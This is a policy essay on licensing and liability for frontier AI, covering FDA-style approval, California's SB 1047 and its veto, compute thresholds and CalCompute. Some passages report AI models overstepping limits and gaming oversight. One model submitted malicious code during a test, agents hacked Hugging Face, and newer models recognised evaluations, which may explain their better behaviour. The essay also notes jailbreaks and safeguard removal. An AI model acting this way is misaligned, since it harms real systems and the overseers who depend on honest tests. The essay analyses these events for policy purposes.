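*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how the FDA oversees a new drug long before deciding whether to approve it. A company tests a molecule on animals, then needs the FDA's permission to test it on people as an investigational new drug. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease. Phase II and III trials examine whether the drug is safe and effective in patients. The FDA follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then submits an enormous dossier, and the FDA decides whether to let it sell the drug. Afterwards the agency can order more trials, monitor reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

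The drug company produces most of the evidence for the FDA's decision, and the trials cost it far more than the decision does. It has a strong reason to take the trials seriously because the newest drugs usually make the most money. A company that deceives the FDA about one drug may wait longer for approval of the next.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certifies an aircraft's design, including all its components, and then certifies the manufacturer to build copies of it (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). Anderljung and colleagues add that even a test flight of an experimental aircraft requires a special certificate, which they treat as a precedent for regulating AI models during development. Certifying the manufacturer has no obvious counterpart in AI, since a computer can copy a model's weights exactly. Certifying the design is harder for AI than for aircraft, because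 a customer may redesign the model after buying it.

### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a duty to test combined with a regulator's power to refuse. Many rules have only one of these. For example, a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not let officials stop a release. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the combination works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

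The regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it isn't clear how large a change should require a new approval. A business other than the developer may also make the change, with less expertise and without the developer's private information about the model.

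The harms must be measurable too. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors know how to detect the damage and roughly what it leads to. Trials also involve enough patients for ordinary statistics to work. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999^3000, or about 0.05.

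Suppose that testers try 3,000 times to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a model, and it refuses every time. The same calculation applies, but the result is much less reassuring. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, an attacker who made 5,000 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of getting the instructions, and could then pass them on. The attacker might also use a jailbreak that none of the testers had thought of, in which case the 3,000 refusals are hardly evidence that the model would refuse.

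Carpenter and Ezell think the deeper problem is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a frontier model, let alone estimate how likely each failure is. They compare this to the stress tests before the 2008 crisis, in which financial regulators checked whether institutions would survive bad conditions but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Someone would also have to check the evidence. As with drugs, the developer would probably run most of the tests, or would have to give outsiders enough access to run them. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who can draw on hundreds of indicators about each bank every quarter. AI developers publish much less, and some do not document the tests they run. Even the FDA has trouble enforcing drug companies' promises. Companies committed to carry out 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008,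 but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

Finally, the regulator must be able to notice when someone develops a product without permission. For frontier AI, the companies that supply computing power could help by reporting the largest training runs, which need huge data centres. Their reports would become less useful if better algorithms let small groups train dangerous models cheaply. Rejecting a dangerous model may also protect the public less than rejecting a dangerous drug, because someone might steal the model and use it.

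Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval may not exist yet but could develop. The FDA took most of a century to reach its present system. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but gave it no power over most drugs before they were sold. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and manufacturers did not have to prove that a drug works until 1962. Medical science advanced over the same period. Regulators can now approve a drug because it shrinks tumours, for instance, without waiting to see whether patients live longer, although researchers still disagree about how far to trust such substitute measures.

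A regulator for AI might learn in a similar way, by collecting test results and incident reports for some years before it had the power to refuse approval. The plan's weakness, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that society may not recover from the worst outcomes. The FDA's powers grew partly in response to crises, but waiting for a crisis is a poor way to learn about models that could start a pandemic, which are the models people most want licensed.

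### The White House considers approval in 2026

After Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking risk that supporters of licensing had described was no longer hypothetical. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order requiring advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this with the FDA's review of drugs. Castro reports the remark in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, along with the administration's subsequent retreat. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, said that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The order that President Trump signed in June disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Senator Adam Schiff has since proposed one in his MONITOR Act.

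"Proven safe" is a stricter standard than the FDA applies. Cancer doctors routinely prescribe drugs that can damage the heart, because the cancer is more dangerous. Marcus had described the FDA's approach more accurately in 2023, when he said that a developer should have to show why the benefits outweigh the harms. Under that standard, a regulator could approve a model that helps some hackers if it helped defenders more. The regulator would have to estimate both effects, which is harder than measuring a drug's effect on a patient, since most of the people a hacker harms will never have used the model.

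### Regulatory capture and the concentration of power

OpenAI's support for licensing made many people suspect regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. A licence seems well suited to this, because a company that has one benefits whenever a rival cannot get one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that training costs would keep falling, so a licensing law could not keep capable models out of the wrong hands for long. Meanwhile, the law would leave the market to a few companies. If everybody built on the same few models, a flaw in one would affect many products.

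Jeremy Howard, the critic from the GPT-2 debate, was more worried about political power. Anderljung and colleagues thank him for feedback on their paper, but his *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues against it at length. Howard pointed out that when a regulator keeps a powerful model from the public, the developer still has it, and the government may too, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. He preferred to leave development open and regulate harmful uses.

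Supporters of licensing mostly accept that this danger exists. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies to help smaller developers comply, waiting periods before officials could take jobs in the industry, and powers to act against companies that abused their position. If only the most capable models needed licences, most AI businesses would not have to apply for one, since they adapt other companies' models instead of training their own. But those that depend on open-weight models would suffer if a regulator stopped developers from publishing the best ones.

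Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work only when an industry has few companies, because officials can watch five developers closely but not five thousand. If so, licensing requires some market concentration, however carefully the rules are drafted. How much this matters depends on how concentrated the industry would be without licences. If training costs will leave only a handful of frontier developers anyway, licensing adds little concentration and gives the public some control over them. If Narayanan and Kapoor were right about falling costs, licensing would reduce competition in exchange for control that would soon be lost.

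OpenAI's later change of tone suggests that it did not see licensing purely as an advantage. But a rule can favour large companies whether or not they asked for it.

### Whether licensing distracts from present harms

Montgomery told the senators that debating a new agency should not slow down regulation of "real risks right now". The senators evidently had such risks in mind, since they asked Altman about songs in the style of Garth Brooks, false information about polling places, and the survival of local newspapers. A licence based on tests for self-replication would not have addressed any of these.

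Anderljung and colleagues replied that licensing should be one part of a larger set of policies, and that governments should urgently deal with the harms of existing systems. Some of their proposals would also help with those harms. Whistleblower protection, for example, is as useful to an employee who discovers bias in a model as to one who discovers a dangerous ability.

There is little evidence that a dramatic danger crowded out a dull one in Congress, although its time is limited and this can happen. Senator Christopher Coons complained at the same hearing that Congress had already failed to regulate social media or protect people's data, and those failures began well before anyone proposed licences for language models. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework tried to address both kinds of risk, combining licences with rules on deepfakes and the protection of children, but it did not become law.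 Since 2023 it has also become harder to separate present harms from those licensing would try to prevent, and an AI-assisted attack on a hospital is an example of both.

### Whether reviews could keep up

Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that government review is too slow for an industry in which developers often release new models within months. The FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Castro adds that foreign developers would face fewer constraints in the meantime.

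AI models are improving so quickly that a year-long review would leave a developer selling a badly outdated one. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models finished a year later could handle tasks about ten times as long (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). With a one-month review, the gap would be only about 20%.

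The objection therefore rules out a review on the FAA's timetable, but not every review. Developers already spend time testing models before release. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for well over six months between finishing its training and releasing it. An agency that followed the tests as they happened, as the FDA does, could review the model during that time and might delay its release by only a few weeks.

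The licensing agency would also have to keep its standards up to date. Mark and Scher, who favour approval, concede that American agencies' rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. The agency might then decide quickly but use tests designed for the previous generation of models. Congress could let it change the tests without following those procedures, but this would give officials more discretion.

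### Whether a licence would restrict free speech

Castro rejects the comparison with drugs altogether, because a drug acts physically on a body, while an AI model is an information product, more like software or a book. American law punishes fraud and defamation after publication but does not generally make authors ask permission first. Former national security officials are an exception. They must submit their books for review, which Castro notes has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts.

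Mark and Scher examine how courts might apply the First Amendment to each part of a model. They think the training algorithms that engineers write are probably protected as speech, because people read and discuss them, but that the weights probably are not. In a 1990s case about an encryption program, an appeals court distinguished code that people read from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher argue that trillions of numerical weights are closer to object code. They expect courts to protect what a model writes when a person uses it to express something, much as they protect other tools of expression. All of this is uncertain, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

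Even if models are protected, the government could still require licences under four conditions that Mark and Scher list: the law must set clear standards, the agency must decide promptly, the developer must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. Prompt decisions would partly answer Castro's complaint about delay. But the last condition fits badly with Hassett's idea that a model must be "proven safe", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the constitutional rule, the agency would have to show that the model is dangerous.

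(If a court found that the law restricted speech without regard to its content, these safeguards would not be necessary. A test for whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon plainly does concern content, so a cautious legislature would include them.)

Rules about content must also serve a compelling public interest and go no further than necessary. Mark and Scher are encouraged by *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. They think this reasoning could extend to models that help people make biological weapons, but that some judges would find the risk of losing human control over AI too speculative. If they are right, a licensing law would be easier to defend in court as a safeguard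 against misuse than as a safeguard against the self-copying systems that Altman described.

Castro therefore seems to overstate what the Constitution forbids, but he also raises a political concern. He asks how Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War would have gone if the government could have held up all of the company's new models. Anderljung and colleagues also feared abuse by "narrow political interests". Clear standards and access to the courts would help, but a lawsuit can take longer than a model stays competitive, so a company might give in to an unlawful demand to avoid the delay.

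### Whether current tests could support a decision

A licensing agency needs tests that can separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Most official standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and deal with systems built for a single task.

Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, and an agency could reasonably cite that result in refusing or restricting release. If the model had failed every attempt, the agency would have learned less, because a better prompt or an additional tool might have let it succeed. Anderljung and colleagues warned about such improvements after release.

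Measurement has become harder since then, as METR emphasised in the title of its November report. The best public models can now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Testers need even longer tasks to find the limits of such a model, and they need people to attempt those tasks to learn how long they take. This is slow and expensive, and the new tasks may soon be too easy for the next model.

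Some models also recognise tests. A molecule acts on the liver the same way whether or not it is in a trial, but a model may respond to signs that someone is evaluating it. Carpenter and Ezell mentioned this possibility in 2024. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project while the AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute later replayed the situation with other models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. A regulator cannot tell from the lower attack rate alone whether these models were safer or behaved well because they had recognised the test.

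Researchers can gather evidence from a model's internal workings as well as its answers, although Carpenter and Ezell were unsure how well these methods would work on large models. Testers can remove safeguards to see the worst a model might do. A limited release to selected users is probably the closest thing to a clinical trial. Anthropic's Project Glasswing partly served this purpose, though its partners were security teams, who were unlikely to misuse the model.

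With current tests, an agency could defend refusing a model in which it had observed a dangerous ability, at least if that ability was hacking. It could not honestly certify that a frontier model was "proven safe". A law that demanded such proof would either block every new model or push officials into approving models on evidence they knew was inadequate. A more workable licence might allow release on conditions, with monitoring and a review date, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed for uncertain cases. The FDA's experience with unfinished studies suggests that the agency would need to withdraw permission from companies that ignored the conditions, although for open-weight models this would come too late.

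## California's SB 1047: a duty of care before release

Under California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), developers would have decided for themselves whether a frontier model was safe enough to release, without needing an agency's approval. But they would have had to take reasonable care over that decision and keep records of it, and the state could have sued them for carelessness. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

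### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated both compute figures every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

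The bill aimed to prevent four kinds of "critical harms" that a model caused or "materially enabled". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The fourth covered other harms of comparable severity. Harm did not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

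Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, including harms from versions that other people had modified, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request.

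Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The same rules applied to internal use, except for training and reasonable evaluation.

A senior executive then had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, but not until 30 days after the first release or use. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. Employees could report dangers to the state without retaliation, even dangers from models too small for the rest of the bill. (The bill also proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute.)

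If a violation harmed people or property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training used $100 million of computing, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, which is small beside a harm of $500 million. But the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive ones, and these could have been far larger.

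### What changed in August 2024

The Senate passed an earlier, stricter version by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). After months of criticism from AI companies, Wiener announced amendments on 15 August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists revised drafts dated 19 and 22 August.

| | Before the amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the model was safe | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harms |
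| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
| False statements to the state | Possible prosecution for perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuned models | No minimum cost | More than $10 million of fine-tuning |

A developer could meet the new legal standard through its conduct, even if its model later proved dangerous. The earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", had seemed to require confidence about the outcome, which no available test could justify. The bill also lost the Frontier Model Division. A state body to oversee model development had been central to the bill since at least March, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). Without it, the state would have had fewer specialists who could tell whether a developer's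 tests were any good.

The limit on penalties probably weakened the bill most. A careless developer whose model caused no harm would usually have paid nothing, so the financial incentive again depended on harm occurring, with the problems Shavell identified. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction to stop a release before anyone was hurt. But the developer could submit its compliance statement a month after release, so the attorney general would often have needed a whistleblower or a safety protocol that revealed the problem to act in time.

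Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in July, when it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop the new division and most enforcement before harm occurred, and to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, with courts considering the quality of their safety plans. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain and still found parts of it ambiguous. The letter helped Wiener present the bill as workable for a frontier developer, but it also showed how much influence such a developer could have over the rules it would have to follow.

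The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 votes to 9.

### Who supported and opposed the bill

Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That May, several of them had pledged at a summit in Seoul to test their models for severe risks and to withhold any model whose risks they could not reduce enough.

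Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote a joint letter supporting the bill with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. They called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and complained that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more rules than potentially catastrophic AI systems. To reassure opponents, they stressed that the bill required no licence, relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and did not make a company pay for a catastrophe it had taken reasonable care to prevent. Someone who distrusts the companies could see those features as weaknesses.

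At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies also wrote to Newsom in support. Their view deserves some weight, since they knew the developers' safety work firsthand and several were contradicting their employers.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who helped start the modern boom in image recognition, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. She also expected it to make companies reluctant to publish models that universities depend on, and thought it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. The August amendments later addressed some of her objections about shutting down and fine-tuning published models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted lawmakers to regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying technology.

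OpenAI objected mainly to the state's role. It argued that Congress should make rules about national security, and that SB 1047 could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving, because it applied to any developer that did business in the state. He also noted that Congress had not acted.

Eight of California's representatives in Congress also opposed the bill, an unusual intervention in state politics, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. They thought the science of measuring AI risks was too immature and noted that the bill referred developers to federal guidance that did not yet exist.

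Both sides claimed public support. A YouGov poll for a group that co-sponsored the bill found that 78% of American voters supported it, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found only 28% support among Californians. The first poll described tests that would prevent attacks on the power grid and mentioned no cost. The second mentioned fines on "small startup companies", though few such companies could have spent $100 million training a model. People evidently liked the idea of safety testing, but neither poll shows much about their views of the bill itself.

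### Whether the duty added anything to negligence law

Some supporters answered charges of overreach by pointing out that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care. Victims can sue a company whose carelessness injures them, with or without SB 1047. If the bill only repeated this duty, it would have done little harm but also added little protection.

SB 1047 would have changed what happens before and during a lawsuit. In an ordinary negligence case, someone has to be injured and then show that the company's carelessness caused the injury. Under the bill, a court could have issued an injunction without an injured victim. An AI developer sued for negligence would probably argue that the criminal who used its model caused the harm. This defence would have been weaker in a suit by the attorney general, because the bill covered harm that a model "materially enabled".

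The bill would also have given courts evidence, including the protocol, the test records and the auditor's report, which an ordinary plaintiff might spend years trying to get from the company. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how well it followed its protocol and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. This comparison could have raised standards if one company improved its testing and others had to keep up. But if every company tested badly, each could have argued that its testing was no worse than the others'.

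SB 1047 would have done little about harms too large for a developer to pay for. It would have let courts disregard company structures designed to avoid liability, which would have stopped a developer from hiding its money in an affiliate. But it did not require developers to carry insurance or set money aside, so most of the harm from a trillion-dollar catastrophe would have gone uncompensated.

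### Whether a developer can answer for modified models

Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought a model's developer should not be responsible for what its users built, just as nobody would hold the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. LeCun warned that holding developers liable in this way would end the open release of powerful models.

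News reports sometimes understated the developer's responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability for models that developers "directly control". The shutdown requirement was limited to models under the developer's control, so a developer did not have to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers. But the ban on unreasonably risky releases also covered harm from copies that had left the developer's control.

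Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and a criminal spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards, then uses the model to do $600 million of damage to a water system. Under the bill, a court would have asked whether the company took reasonable care when it released the model. The company would have had a good defence if it had tested the model with the safeguards removed and found that it still could not help much with such an attack. If the tests had shown that the model could plan the attack, the company would have struggled to justify publishing the weights. Another company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning the model, and used enough computing power, would itself have become the responsible developer.

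(The bill's wording on cheap modifications was odd. Its definition of a "derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, though removing safeguards can cost far less. It isn't clear whether the legislature intended this. A court might still have found that the original model "materially enabled" the harm.)

Ng's comparison is only partly convincing here. A motor manufacturer can do little to keep its motors out of bombs, and a bomb maker can easily buy another motor, but an AI developer can test for particular dangerous abilities and choose to host a model instead of publishing it. The comparison works better for general skills. As with Claude Mythos Preview, a developer cannot make a model good at finding software flaws for defenders alone. The bill would probably have let a developer host such a model with safeguards, but made publishing its weights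 very risky.

Courts usually consider benefits when they decide whether a risk is unreasonable, so a developer could have argued that an open release helped defenders, researchers and competition. Developers would rarely have needed this argument in 2024. Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the bill's threshold. Lessig expected the bill to make open models more popular, because businesses would trust them more.

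### Whether vague standards would stop releases

Terms such as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" leave much to the discretion of a judge, who would probably be ruling with hindsight after a disaster. A developer might respond by delaying a harmless model or not publishing it at all. The timetable would have made this worse, because penalties could apply to violations from the start of 2026, while the state had until the start of 2027 to issue guidance for developers.

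Doctors, builders and car manufacturers also work under a duty of reasonable care, and they continue to sell their services and products. But they can draw on long-established professional practice, while AI developers in 2024 had published only a few safety frameworks and disagreed about which tests mattered. The companies' promises in Seoul suggest that they could understand such duties, but each company could decide what its own promise meant.

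How much a vague law deters a company from releasing a model also depends on what the company gains by releasing it. In another invented example, a developer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay $5 billion, which is an expected cost of $5 million. That would not stop it from releasing a hosted model worth $300 million. But a company that gives its weights away may gain only goodwill and some help from outside programmers, so $5 million plus lawyers' fees could change its decision. LeCun's fear for open models therefore seems more reasonable than a general prediction that companies would stop releasing models. Since the bill never took effect, nobody can check either prediction against experience.

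### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and thought the state might well need its own law if Congress did nothing. But he objected to how SB 1047 selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

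Newsom's first complaint implies that the bill should have covered more models, and his second that it should have covered fewer. The two are compatible if size is the wrong measure. But the bill used size only to decide which developers had to assess their models. Whether they could release a model then depended on the risk they found, so they could have released a large model with no dangerous abilities. Newsom's complaint about small models was stronger, because the bill did not require anyone to assess them.

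Judging a model's danger by where it is used would also have missed some of the harms the legislature feared most, because someone could plan a biological attack with a chatbot at home, which is not an obviously high-risk setting.

The Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for vetoing the bill, which it said would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, called the veto a lost opportunity to put responsible limits on AI development.

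California passed a narrower disclosure law, SB 53, the following year. State officials decided that the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing fell below the law's reporting threshold, so OpenAI did not have to report it. Pho reports that Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

SB 1047 might have done better. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in a way that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, which arguably describes the hack. The duties that began before training would have applied, but the ban on risky releases would not have, since OpenAI was evaluating its agents. All of this assumes OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the model.

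Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In November 2026 his administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Some of these proposals go further than the bill he vetoed.

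### Whether training compute is a good sign of danger

OpenAI's release of its first o1 models in September 2024, the same month as the veto, gave Newsom's argument some support. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and the model did much better at mathematics and programming than earlier ones. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in those subjects, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Such models also improve when they have longer to work on a question, and because this extra computing happens during use, it does not count as training compute.

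Developers would also have had to decide which computing to count toward a model's total. They often use one model to write training material for another, and it is unclear whether the first model's computing belongs in the second's total. Training runs also fail and restart from a saved copy, which complicates the count. If a model keeps learning while people use it, its total may never stop rising. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law could answer these questions, but they also think different states might answer them differently and companies might arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

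In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource". According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, the 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

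Because its threshold could not have changed before 2027, SB 1047 would have missed most of the year's Claude models, though it might have covered the most capable ones. The annual updates would have helped only partly, since the agency could lower the compute figure but not the $100 million minimum. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a model trained with half as many would cost $50 million and stay outside the law, however dangerous it was.

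A legislature could look for a better measure of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits that depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms, but as Kaplan notes, it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A law that relied on loss alone could have missed the improvement in o1.

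SB 1047 used a model's size to decide which developers had to test for dangerous abilities. Applying the law only to models with such abilities seems more direct, but it would give developers a reason not to look for them, and the abilities may appear during training, before anybody has tested for them.

### Regulating models, uses or companies

Rules about how AI is used, which Ng and LeCun preferred, also have problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments when AI affected decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. It defined these decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Such a law could burden thousands of ordinary businesses and still do nothing about a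 model that deceives its users, because they cannot inspect its training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies that develop frontier models. A law might apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI, which they expect would cover a handful of firms. The law would then cover all of a firm's models, including small ones like o1-mini. It would also cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a spy on the staff, theft of a secret training method, or a risky combination of models inside the company.

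They compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A developer could report regularly on new abilities and the precautions it had taken. It would also report any major decision in between, such as a release, without having to argue whether a modified system counted as a "new model".

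Their proposal specifies who should follow the rules, but not what the rules should be. They mention options ranging from publishing information to oversight as strict as that of nuclear power plants, and say they might disagree with each other about the right level. The proposal answers Newsom's complaint about size but not LeCun's complaint about liability, because it would still allow a duty of care before release.

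A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, as they do in banking and labour law, and that the attempt would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. They also discuss a compromise under which a company that trains even one model above a compute threshold must follow rules for all its activities. If Anthropic's largest models took more than 10^26 operations to train, the rules would also have covered its smaller Claude models.

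The more serious gap is that a company could spend too little to be covered and still produce a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if such models spread widely. Strict controls on possessing them would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries, so they put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

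## CalCompute: public support for research as part of regulation

SB 1047 also proposed CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that academics and startups could use cheaply. Some supporters hoped that one law could both restrain the largest AI companies and help outsiders study what those companies build. SB 53, the disclosure law that California passed a year later, also included CalCompute, but the state had not funded it by late 2026.

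### The gap between universities and companies

Universities produced many of the ideas behind today's models, but later gains came largely from making models bigger. Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and xAI have hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025). The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) reported that a network shared by more than 20 California campuses had 1,044 GPUs in March 2026.

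If each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a company with 100,000 GPUs could train a model that needs 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047, in about 29 days. The campus network would need about seven and a half years, and nobody could use it for anything else during that time.

The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the state to fund the cluster, reports that academics ran 60% of large-scale AI projects a decade ago and run almost none now. It also reports that the largest academic model used 1% as much computing power as the largest industrial one.

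But much safety research doesn't require training a frontier model. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym, the hacking test that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. A university group can also study deception or weak safeguards in an open-weight model with a small fraction of the chips needed to train it. CalCompute would help with this work, but it would not let anyone examine a closed model like Mythos.

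### What California has done about CalCompute

*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office on SB 1047, described CalCompute as low-cost computing for researchers and startups. Under SB 53, a 14-member consortium chooses the users and must recommend how to run and fund the cluster. Under the California Government Code, the Secretary of Government Operations appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists.

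The consortium should try to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. Donations might speed up the project, but if AI companies paid for the cluster, it would be awkward to investigate their models there. The law's stated aim is AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but it reserves no computing time for safety research, so a group studying deception could have to compete for chips with a startup building a sales assistant.

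The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it, so the deadline may not be binding. The California Assembly Budget Committee's June 2026 report on the state budget lists nothing for CalCompute under the university or the Government Operations Agency. It does include one technology manager and $360,000 of temporary help to carry out SB 53. In May the consortium still had no members, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does*, and in August the state's register of required reports showed no filing. A private nonprofit, also called CalCompute, has sought about $13,700 to write its own framework report, but it has no official role.

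Opponents of SB 1047 predicted something like this, and so far they have been right. In August 2024, eight trade and policy organisations complained in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that legislators had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study, which might "never see the light of day".

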